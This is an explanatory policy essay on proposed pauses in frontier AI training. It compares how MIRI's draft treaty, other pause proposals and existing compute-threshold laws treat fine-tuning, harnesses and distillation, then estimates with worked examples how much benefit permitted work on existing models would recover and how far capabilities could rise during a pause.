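| Prompts and harnesses | Legal, though regulators could restrict some research | Legal on models up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal, but AI companies couldn't run tests on their own chips |
| Retrieval and tools | Legal | Legal on models up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal |
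| More computation per answer | Legal, with monitoring of large clusters | Legal on models up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal for customers |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Free up to 10²² FLOP, banned above 10²³ | Unclear how it counts | Not on AI companies' chips |
| Distillation | Same limits, or up to 10²⁴ for a student trained from scratch | Legal if the student stays within 10²⁴ FLOP | Not on AI companies' chips |
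| Serving software | Legal, though regulators could restrict some research | Legal | Legal |
| New chips | Production continues, research on better designs stops | Legal, but states report where large numbers of chips are | Legal |

### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work. They define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, but not a new prompt, harness or search tool, or a longer chain of reasoning.

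The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

"Post-training" here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, so the lower limit would apply to continued pre-training of the kind Cursor did on Kimi K2.5, even if it closely resembled ordinary pre-training. Scher and colleagues chose a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their weights were public. Governments couldn't stop people from using those models, but they could limit how much anyone changed them.

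The definitions leave open whether successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might split a large run into several small ones. They also don't clearly cover answers that a model generates in advance for later training. If generating answers takes three quarters of the computation in reinforcement learning, and a developer does that part separately so that it doesn't count, the same limit allows four times as much training.

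The treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations and work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A hospital group that wanted to train a large model on radiological images would therefore have a legal way to do so, while a company that wanted to build a better general assistant would not.

### Harness research

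The main text appears to permit harness work. Its definition of frontier methods covers model designs, data and training algorithms, but leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. The article on research restricts work on better ways of *training* general-purpose systems.

In their notes on that article, Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that the restrictions need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including research into better inference algorithms, since models could otherwise keep improving under a fixed cap. In a later note, they give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model much better on a critical test. They want the technical body to track such discoveries and adjust the rules if necessary.

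Only the articles would be binding, so most harness work would probably be legal when the agreement took effect. But the technical body could later make it illegal by redrawing the boundary of restricted research, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an emergency, the body's director could redraw the boundary immediately for 30 days.

The agreement would be more likely to allow a specialised harness than a general one, because it explicitly permits research on specific applications. The Latch harness for spatial biology and the retrieval system for German law are both examples. Meta-Harness is more likely to be restricted, since it is a general method for raising a model's scores. Coding harnesses are harder to classify because they serve one kind of work, but AI researchers also use them to develop better AI.

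A ban on harness research would be much harder to enforce than a cap on training. The agreement would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 8 bits per parameter, so a small team could test harnesses on a strong open-weight model without being monitored. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with researchers to detect forbidden research. The agreement would also forbid publishing, funding or teaching it. These rules might keep new harness methods from spreading, even if they couldn't keep individual engineers from finding them.

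### Serving costs under the agreement

The same ambiguity applies to serving software. Speculative decoding is technically an advance in inference algorithms, although it gives the same answers for less money. It would stay legal under the articles alone. A faster kernel could be more of a problem, because the same program often speeds up training, and the articles restrict research that would dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop more dangerous systems.

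Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, though the treaty's council could limit annual production to replacements and modest growth. Research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them would stop, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and make a secret data centre easier to hide.

Owners could still replace old chips with the best existing ones. SemiAnalysis' comparison of the H100 and GB200 suggests that this could cut serving costs sevenfold or more where the older chips are still in use. After that, the yearly fall of about 30% in hardware costs would largely end. The earlier estimate has the cost of running existing models falling by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year. Without the fall in hardware costs, that factor would be only about 1.05 to 1.25.

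Inspections could raise the cost of running models. To make sure chips are running models and not training them, the technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, the numerical precision they use or the speed of their memory. Scher and colleagues note that inference can run on much slower connections than training, so limiting connection speed might add little cost. Limiting memory speed would be expensive, because halving it would roughly double the cost of each token on a chip serving one user. If inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

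### What the thresholds allow

An H100 can carry out 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training rarely uses all of that capacity. At 40% use, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²³ FLOP in about three days. The table also gives the rental cost at $2 per chip per hour.

| Training compute | Status for an existing model | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost |
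|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Highest amount without approval | 7 hours | $14,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Highest amount with approval | 2.9 days | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 29 days | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned | 8 years | $140 million |

Training at 8-bit precision can roughly halve these times, but it wouldn't help a developer stay under the limit, because the agreement counts the 8-bit operations in full.

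For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the post-training limit is 10²³ FLOP, or 0.1% of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute. For this model, that could be up to 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit.

But fine-tuning usually takes less compute than percentages suggest. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Training a model with 16 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on Toolformer's 262 million tokens would therefore take only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer could train that model on about a trillion tokens, far more text than most companies own. The limit matters more for continued pre-training of larger models, because 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on only about 170 billion tokens.

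Reinforcement learning can use far more compute. The next table converts the training runs described earlier from chip-hours to FLOP, again assuming H100s at 40% utilization. This assumption probably makes the first three figures too high, because generating text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does.

| Training | Approximate FLOP | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' coding student | 1.4 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
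| On-policy distillation of Qwen3-8B | 2.6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1 | 10²⁴ | Banned |

The DeepSeek figure is the difference between Scher and colleagues' totals for the two models, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both totals are rounded, so the true difference could be much smaller, but even a fifth of the figure would exceed the limit.

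Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models. Epoch AI estimated that turning GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute. A 20% increase on a 10²⁶ FLOP model would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 200 times the limit. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model's reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as its pre-training. That much reinforcement learning on a 10²⁶ FLOP model would be 1,000 times the limit. The agreement would therefore let companies adapt old models to their own documents and narrow tasks, but it would rule out reinforcement learning on the scale used for recent frontier models.

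For small companies, the effective limit might be closer to 10²² FLOP. Above that, a $20,000 fine-tuning run would need inspectors from two governments, who would see all of its code and data. Some companies would prefer to improve their harness instead.

The lower limit is also easier to break in secret. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, a hidden group could pass the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks without owning enough chips to attract monitoring.

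### Proposals that limit something other than training

Miotti's proposal would require states to ban the development, possession and use of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule, so people would have to stop using it. They could still build better harnesses, but only around weaker models. Anyone developing or using a model trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP would need safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Even GPT-J, the 2021 model behind Toolformer, took about 15 times the 10²¹ FLOP threshold to train.

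States would review Miotti's thresholds at least once a year and expect to lower them, partly because of "the discovery of new prompting techniques". Better harnesses would therefore lower the cap. Scher and colleagues' notes address the same problem by restricting the research behind such improvements.

Anthony Aguirre proposes global limits on both training and inference in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. Advanced chips could also have a built-in limit on how fast a model runs. This would directly restrict long reasoning and large teams of agents, which the other proposals mostly leave unrestricted.

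Aguirre's method of counting would also change how a cap treats distillation. According to the *Keep the Future Human* website, the total for an AI output includes every computation that could have affected it, such as training the model and producing its data. If another AI wrote some of that data, its computation counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. A student model trained with 10²³ FLOP on answers from a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would therefore have the teacher's computation added to its total. An agent's total would grow with every step, because each call builds on the output of earlier ones.

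Aguirre also uses liability to favour smaller systems. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Ordinary liability rules would apply to models trained and run at no more than a tenth of the caps, so a company could reduce its legal risk by using less computation per answer.

The AI Futures Project wants to regulate companies' use of chips, and it offers several options. In the strictest, AI companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. They could not fine-tune a model even if a customer paid for it. Other companies could still fine-tune open-weight models on their own chips.

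This rule would also move harness research out of the leading AI companies. Testing a new harness on a company's own model counts as internal use, so Anthropic couldn't compare 60 versions of Claude Code overnight on its own chips. LangChain, as a customer, could buy the same model calls. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep making inference more efficient during such a pause. It lists this among the pause's drawbacks, but it would be one of the main benefits for users of existing models.

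A milder option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. They could use the remaining 5% for anything, including training. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that 5% would be 50,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months at 40% utilization. The rule would slow frontier training without limiting the size of training runs. It would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders or training on customers' data. This would close a gap in Scher and colleagues' draft that companies could exploit by generating data in advance.

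Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If auditors counted automated harness search as AI research, companies would have to use an older model to write new harnesses. The last option would cap each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month. A harness that made a model more dangerous would count toward that cap even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

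Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries would first stop all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips were only running existing models. Chips restricted this way couldn't do fine-tuning or distillation either, so this stage would be stricter about small training runs than Scher and colleagues' agreement.

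Training would later resume under rules that required companies to publish their AI research, so a better harness or serving method discovered at one company would be available to all of them. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, publishing the same discovery could be illegal if regulators had prohibited that kind of research.

### How existing laws count modifications and distillation

Current laws use compute to determine which developers have to publish safety plans, assess risks or report incidents, but they don't cap compute. Their definitions still show how legislators have counted changes made after pre-training.

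California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward that threshold. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would be covered, even if it split the work into several runs. The Californian wording is stricter on this point than Scher and colleagues' draft.

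The law probably doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. It applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold, and a fine-tuning run adds very little.

A developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially", and large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they judge this. A new harness alone probably doesn't qualify, because the law's definition of deployment lists modifying a model and combining it with other software separately. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the main definitions every year, so they could change.

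New York has adopted almost the same definition. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it.

The original act also covered distillation. It applied to a smaller model trained on a frontier model or its output if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shen and colleagues' $2,000 student model and the distillation of Qwen3-8B would both have been far below that threshold.

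In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the distillation clause. A student model trained from scratch with 10²⁴ operations, on the answers of a teacher model trained with 10²⁶, now falls outside both states' definitions, however well it performs.

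The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release, so the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers counts towards the student's total, though the act doesn't mention the teacher's own training. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 330 times the most that Scher and colleagues would allow.

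None of these totals includes harnesses, retrieval or tools. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it access to tools or data or combining it with other software. Under that definition, connecting a model to a search engine would have counted as a modification, just as fine-tuning would.

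## How much forgone benefit the permitted work would replace

With continued frontier training, AI would become more useful both because new models arrive and because people make better use of existing ones. A pause stops the new models but, depending on the wording of the rule, leaves much of the other work alone. The share of the expected gain that would still arrive is

*R* = (*V*ₚ − *V*₀) / (*V*ₙ − *V*₀)

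*V*₀ is the value of AI's work today, *V*ₚ is its value after a period of permitted work on existing models, and *V*ₙ is its value after the same period with new models as well. Each value is summed over the tasks people give to AI, so *R* covers much less than a forecast for the whole economy would.

### A worked account

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a software repair is worth $50 if correct and does $20 of damage if faulty. Its expected value is *V* = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*, where *p* is the probability that the repair is correct, *B* is the benefit if it is, *L* is the damage if it isn't, and *c* is the cost of the repair.

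| Situation | Success rate | Running cost | Value per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | $5 | $3 |
| After permitted work | 50% | $1 | $14 |
| With a new model and the same cost cut | 70% | $1 | $28 |

Permitted work adds $11 and continued training adds $25, so *R* is 11/25, or 44%. Of the $11, $7 comes from the higher success rate and $4 from the lower running cost.

The result depends on how far the cost of running an existing model falls. If it falls by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year, as estimated earlier, going from $5 to $1 takes roughly three to four years. If the cost has only fallen to $3 by the time of the comparison, permitted work brings the value to $12, a new model brings it to $26, and *R* drops to 39%.

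New models can also cost more to run. *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 2.5 times the price per token of Claude Opus 5.5. If the new model in the example cost $5 per attempt instead of $1, it would be worth $24, and *R* would rise to 52%.

### Tasks with a high or low share

The results are very different for other invented tasks. The table counts negative task values as zero because nobody would choose to run a task at a loss.

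| Task | Today | After permitted work | With a new model | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | $3 | $14 | $28 | 44% |
| Routine paperwork | $0 | $3.72 | $4.04 | 92% |
| Work where failure costs $200 | $0 | $0 | $24 | 0% |
| Task no current model can do | $0 | $0 | $21 | 0% |

The paperwork is worth $6 when done correctly, and a mistake costs $2. Today's model succeeds 80% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, so each attempt loses 60 cents on average. Permitted work raises the success rate to 84%, and a new model raises it to 88%. Cutting the cost to $1 per attempt makes the task worth automating, and the last few points of accuracy add little.

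When failure costs $200, a system has to succeed just over 80% of the time to be worth running, even if each attempt costs only $1 to run. Permitted work that raises the success rate from 75% to 80% therefore adds nothing, while a new model that reaches 90% is worth $24 per attempt. If permitted work raised the rate to 82% instead, *R* would rise from zero to 17%.

In the last row, permitted work raises the success rate from 0% to 5%, and a new model raises it to 60%. If each failure loses $20, a 5% success rate is useless. But suppose a proof assistant catches every mistake, so each failed attempt costs only the $1 needed to run it. An owner who keeps trying needs 20 attempts on average and makes $30 per solved problem, compared with about $48 using the new model, so *R* is 62%. This works only if the model has some chance of success on every problem and its attempts are independent.

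The overall share depends on how common each kind of task is. With equal numbers of software repairs, paperwork tasks and tasks that no current model can do, permitted work recovers 29% of the total gain. If there are ten times as many paperwork tasks, it recovers 56%.

*R* also tends to fall as a pause gets longer. Suppose that after several years, permitted work has raised the success rate on software repairs to 55%, while new models would have reached 95%, and either system costs 50 cents to run. Permitted work has then added $15 of a possible $43, or 35%. Existing models have become more useful during the pause, but new models would have improved faster.

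### Splitting recent progress by cause

Nobody seems to have measured *R* for real work. It can't be inferred from sales figures, because developers released new models, improved harnesses and cut prices at the same time. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Better models could explain that growth, but so could better software or customers learning what to use the models for.

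Some benchmark results allow a rough split between the gains from tools and those from a newer model. In Anthropic's chart-reading test, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them, and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% with tools. Adding tools to Opus 5 therefore achieved 94% of the gain from adding tools and switching to the newer model together.

The share of the total gain credited to the new model depends on whether the model or the tools are counted first. Without tools, the new model scores 13 points higher than the old one, but when both have tools, it scores only 3 points higher. Counting the new model first therefore gives it 23% of the total gain, while counting the tools first gives it 6%. The second order is the relevant one for a pause, because engineers could still add tools to existing models.

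Better training methods are also hard to separate from larger training runs, because many methods help more in larger runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Researchers who discover such a method during a pause could get only a small part of its benefit from the runs a cap allows.

In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) quotes his own earlier judgement that Claude Opus 4.5 was compelling more because of changes to the Claude Code harness than because of the model. METR's comparison of Claude Code with simpler harnesses doesn't support this, but a harness can also make a product more convenient in ways METR didn't measure.

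The FrontierMath benchmark is a clearer case of gains that required new models. Its hardest tier went from almost entirely unsolved in 2025 to solved in 2026 as stronger models came out. The UK AI Security Institute's rate of about 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens is unlikely to hold for this tier, but even at that rate, gaining 90 points would take more than 30 million times as many tokens. The permitted work would therefore have replaced almost none of the forgone benefit for someone who needed those problems solved.

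### What happens to chips freed from training

A pause would also let companies serve customers with some of the chips they now use to develop models. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. If spending is a fair guide to chip use, using all the chips to serve customers would more than triple Anthropic's serving capacity.

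The increase would be smaller at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, so moving all its research compute to serving would roughly double its serving capacity. In 2024 a larger share went to research. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference that year.

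A training cap might free far fewer chips than these figures suggest, because companies use much of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and Epoch AI had earlier found it at OpenAI. Suppose a company uses a third of its chips for customers and two thirds for research, and final training runs take a quarter of the research share. Stopping only those runs would free a sixth of the company's chips and raise its serving capacity by half. The AI Futures Project's strictest option would free many more, because it would reserve all the chips for customers.

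Extra capacity is valuable while chips are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing 3 to 4 times a year and demand about 10 times. Demand growing that fast would use up a tripling of capacity in about six months. Without new models, demand would probably grow more slowly, so the extra capacity might last longer.

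A company could use the freed chips to give each task more computation, but where extra tokens add little, it would gain more by serving more customers. Suppose a company has enough chips to attempt 1,000 of the software repairs above each month. This work is worth $3,000 with today's model and would be worth $28,000 with a new one. During a pause, improvements to the old model raise the value to $14,000, and the freed chips allow 2,000 more repairs. If the extra repairs are just as valuable, the total is $42,000, which is more than the new model's $28,000. But customers usually buy the most valuable work first, so the extra repairs would probably be worth less. At $4 each, they would bring the total to $22,000 and *R* to 76%, compared with 44% without the freed chips.

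This boost would come only once, and ordinary chip production could soon exceed it. In Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so freeing half would add about 3 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone at the equivalent of 2 million. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers don't use much of the world's AI compute, so freed chips would increase the world's supply by a smaller percentage than any one company's.

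Companies would have good reason to keep the chips in use. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year of 30 September 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a pause left Anthropic with spare capacity, it would still have to pay for the chips, and it could lower prices to attract more use.

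### The case for using what exists

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. It argued that people could enjoy a long "AI summer", in which they benefited from the systems they already had, engineered those systems for everyone's benefit and gave society time to adapt. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the proposed pause would not stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

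Later results allow a rough check of how much value GPT-4's generation still held. GPT-4o, released about a year after the letter, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a simple harness. Suppose a GPT-4o user moved from the worst harness to the best while the running cost fell from $5 to $1. Using the invented dollar values for software repairs, an attempt that was not worth making before would now be worth about $6. An attempt with Opus 4.5 at the same $1 would be worth about $33, so *R* is 19%.

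That figure may be too low, because developers stopped building harnesses for GPT-4o when better models arrived. During a pause, they might have found further improvements. The letter asked for only six months, so most of the benefit would have been delayed rather than lost.

More recently, The Watershed's *A Crowded Frontier* argues that current models are already good enough for most buyers, and that the best balance of usefulness and safety lies close to today's frontier. It predicts that governments will tightly control stronger models, and that most organisations outside cybersecurity will not need one enough to justify the paperwork.

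Some buying patterns fit this view. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) tested the idea that a market leader can eventually offer more performance than ordinary customers can use. In about six weeks of data collected from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to around 400 models, about 80% of the tokens went through models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went through models that cost $5 or more.

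But token counts understate the importance of expensive models. Judging by input prices alone, the 3.3% would bring in at least a fifth as much money as the 80%, and customers presumably pay more because the work is worth more to them. Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, falls between the two groups, so the expensive group doesn't include every strong model. Many large companies also buy directly from developers instead of through OpenRouter.

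### The case for stronger models

People who expect the largest benefits from stronger models are often thinking of science. According to Sacra, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI that does the work of researchers, including designing experiments and interpreting results. A system that can find a new treatment may be worth far more than one that answers emails at a lower cost. If current models can't do scientific research of this kind at all, it belongs in the last row of the table of tasks, where *R* is zero.

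Existing models already contribute to research. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. These models would remain available during a pause, and many researchers have only just started using them. But new models were being released during this period, so the rise doesn't show how much more the existing ones could contribute.

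Someone can accept that delay would forgo large benefits and still support a pause. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for trying hard to make restraint possible, while granting that it could delay the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive today. In this view, a low *R* means that a pause forgoes more benefit, but the loss may be worth accepting if the extra time prevents a catastrophe. A three-year delay only postpones the benefit for a company that wants to automate its accounts, but a patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives.

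### Thompson on the labs' interest in slower progress

In September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", Thompson argued that slower progress would also help the leading labs commercially. He said that models had improved so quickly that they created what he calls overhangs, including a gap between what models can do and what the companies have built around them, and that more time would let the labs close these gaps. Thompson accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere but rejects the philosophy behind it.

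Thompson's experience suggests that much of this work is still to be done. Using agents to write software led him to start several projects, including his own harness, which he found difficult but possible to build. He had expected the companies that make both the model and the harness to earn most of the profits. He became less sure after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft uses one harness with models from several companies, including open-weight models that customers have fine-tuned. If that approach works, many companies could add value to existing models during a pause.

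*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise suggests that an expensive race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Even some supporters of rapid progress see a case for slowing down, which *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

By contrast, Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that the labs can't stop training new models and collect profits from existing ones, because rivals catch up when progress slows and each lab has to reinvest in the next training run to stay ahead. According to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it and profit margins shrink.

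A pause that covered every leading developer would change this calculation. No lab would have to pay for the next frontier run, and current models could earn money for longer because no newer frontier model would displace them. Rivals could still catch up through fine-tuning and distillation where the rules allowed it. That would reduce the leading labs' profits, but customers would get similar models at lower prices, so a pause could still preserve much of the benefit to users.

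## How far capabilities would rise during a pause

The improvements that would make a pause affordable could also defeat part of its purpose. A better harness for finding security flaws in a company's own software is also better at finding them in everyone else's. Extra computation has the same double effect. Models keep improving at computer-security exercises over very long runs, and cheaper serving would let more people pay for such runs.

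### Converting a gain into months

To convert a compute-equivalent gain into time, compare it with the normal growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. If each year training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 and better algorithms triple the value of each operation, *g* is 13.5. A fivefold gain is then worth about 7 months of ordinary progress, and a twentyfold gain about 14 months.

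Both growth figures are uncertain. Epoch AI separates them statistically by comparing frontier models' capabilities with their training compute. MIRI estimates that algorithms contribute a factor of 16 to 60 a year, far above three. The table keeps growth in training compute at a factor of 4.5 a year and varies the growth from algorithms.

| Yearly growth from algorithms | Total yearly growth | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
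|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 7.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 16 | 72 | 4.5 months | 8.4 months |
| 60 | 270 | 3.4 months | 6.4 months |

The faster the frontier normally advances, the less time it takes to make a given gain. MIRI's figures already include post-training, so the last two rows partly count the same improvements twice.

At a rate of progress of 13.5 times a year, the roughly tenfold gain from OpenAI's first reasoning model equals nearly 11 months of progress. Longer thinking alone accounts for about 5 of those months.

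These conversions are only a rough guide, because months of progress on one kind of task doesn't mean equal progress on all the others. Average scores can therefore make a pause look safer than it is. For example, a harness built for computer intrusion could bring a year's progress in that field while barely changing the average.

Growth also isn't steady. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

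The new rate may not last. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with computing power to spare. If so, the jump was partly catch-up, and the long-run rate is somewhere between the old and new rates.

The formula also treats a gain as a single step. If engineers find improvements worth a factor of 20 early in a pause and then nothing more, capabilities advance by the equivalent of 14 months of normal progress, whether the pause lasts three years or five. If progress instead continues at half its normal speed, capabilities advance by 18 months in three years and 30 months in five. Continuing progress overtakes the single step after a little over two years, so evidence that coding harnesses level off matters most for a long pause.

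### Research limits alongside a cap

Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so continuing progress is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could then match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

At MIRI's faster rates, the same developer would need only 13 to 20 months.

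Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, they would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² within four years. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape monitoring, could complete a run of that size in a little over a week. Lowering the cap therefore works only until runs near the cap become too small to detect.

A sudden advance in using existing models would be even harder to contain, because nobody would have to train anything. Once the method became public, anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could apply it the same day. Regulators could lower the cap, but that wouldn't affect the models people already had. Scher and colleagues therefore want rules on research in place before such a discovery.

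The threefold figure may overstate progress under a cap, because many new methods help less in small runs. The size of any overstatement depends on how researchers measured progress. Comparing methods across very different scales mixes the benefit of a better method with the benefit of a larger run. Comparing them every few months at a similar scale mostly avoids this problem. Davidson guesses that AI companies do this, but asks them to publish the data.

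The case against research limits is that they would do harm of their own and are hard to define and verify. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, burden industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They also grant that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. Research limits are hard to define because the same discovery can both cut users' bills and strengthen a dangerous system, as improvements to serving software can.

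Verification is the weakest point because researchers can test many ideas on so few chips that the work would not attract monitoring. Existing AI systems can also do some of the research, so fewer people may have to keep it secret.

But research limits can be useful without stopping all research. If they slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the developer in the example would need about 11 years instead of 4 to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much research would slow if publishing, funding or teaching it were illegal, which nobody has measured for AI.

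### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a small voluntary training pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision.

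Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers kept access to all existing Claude models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to work such as alignment.

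In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

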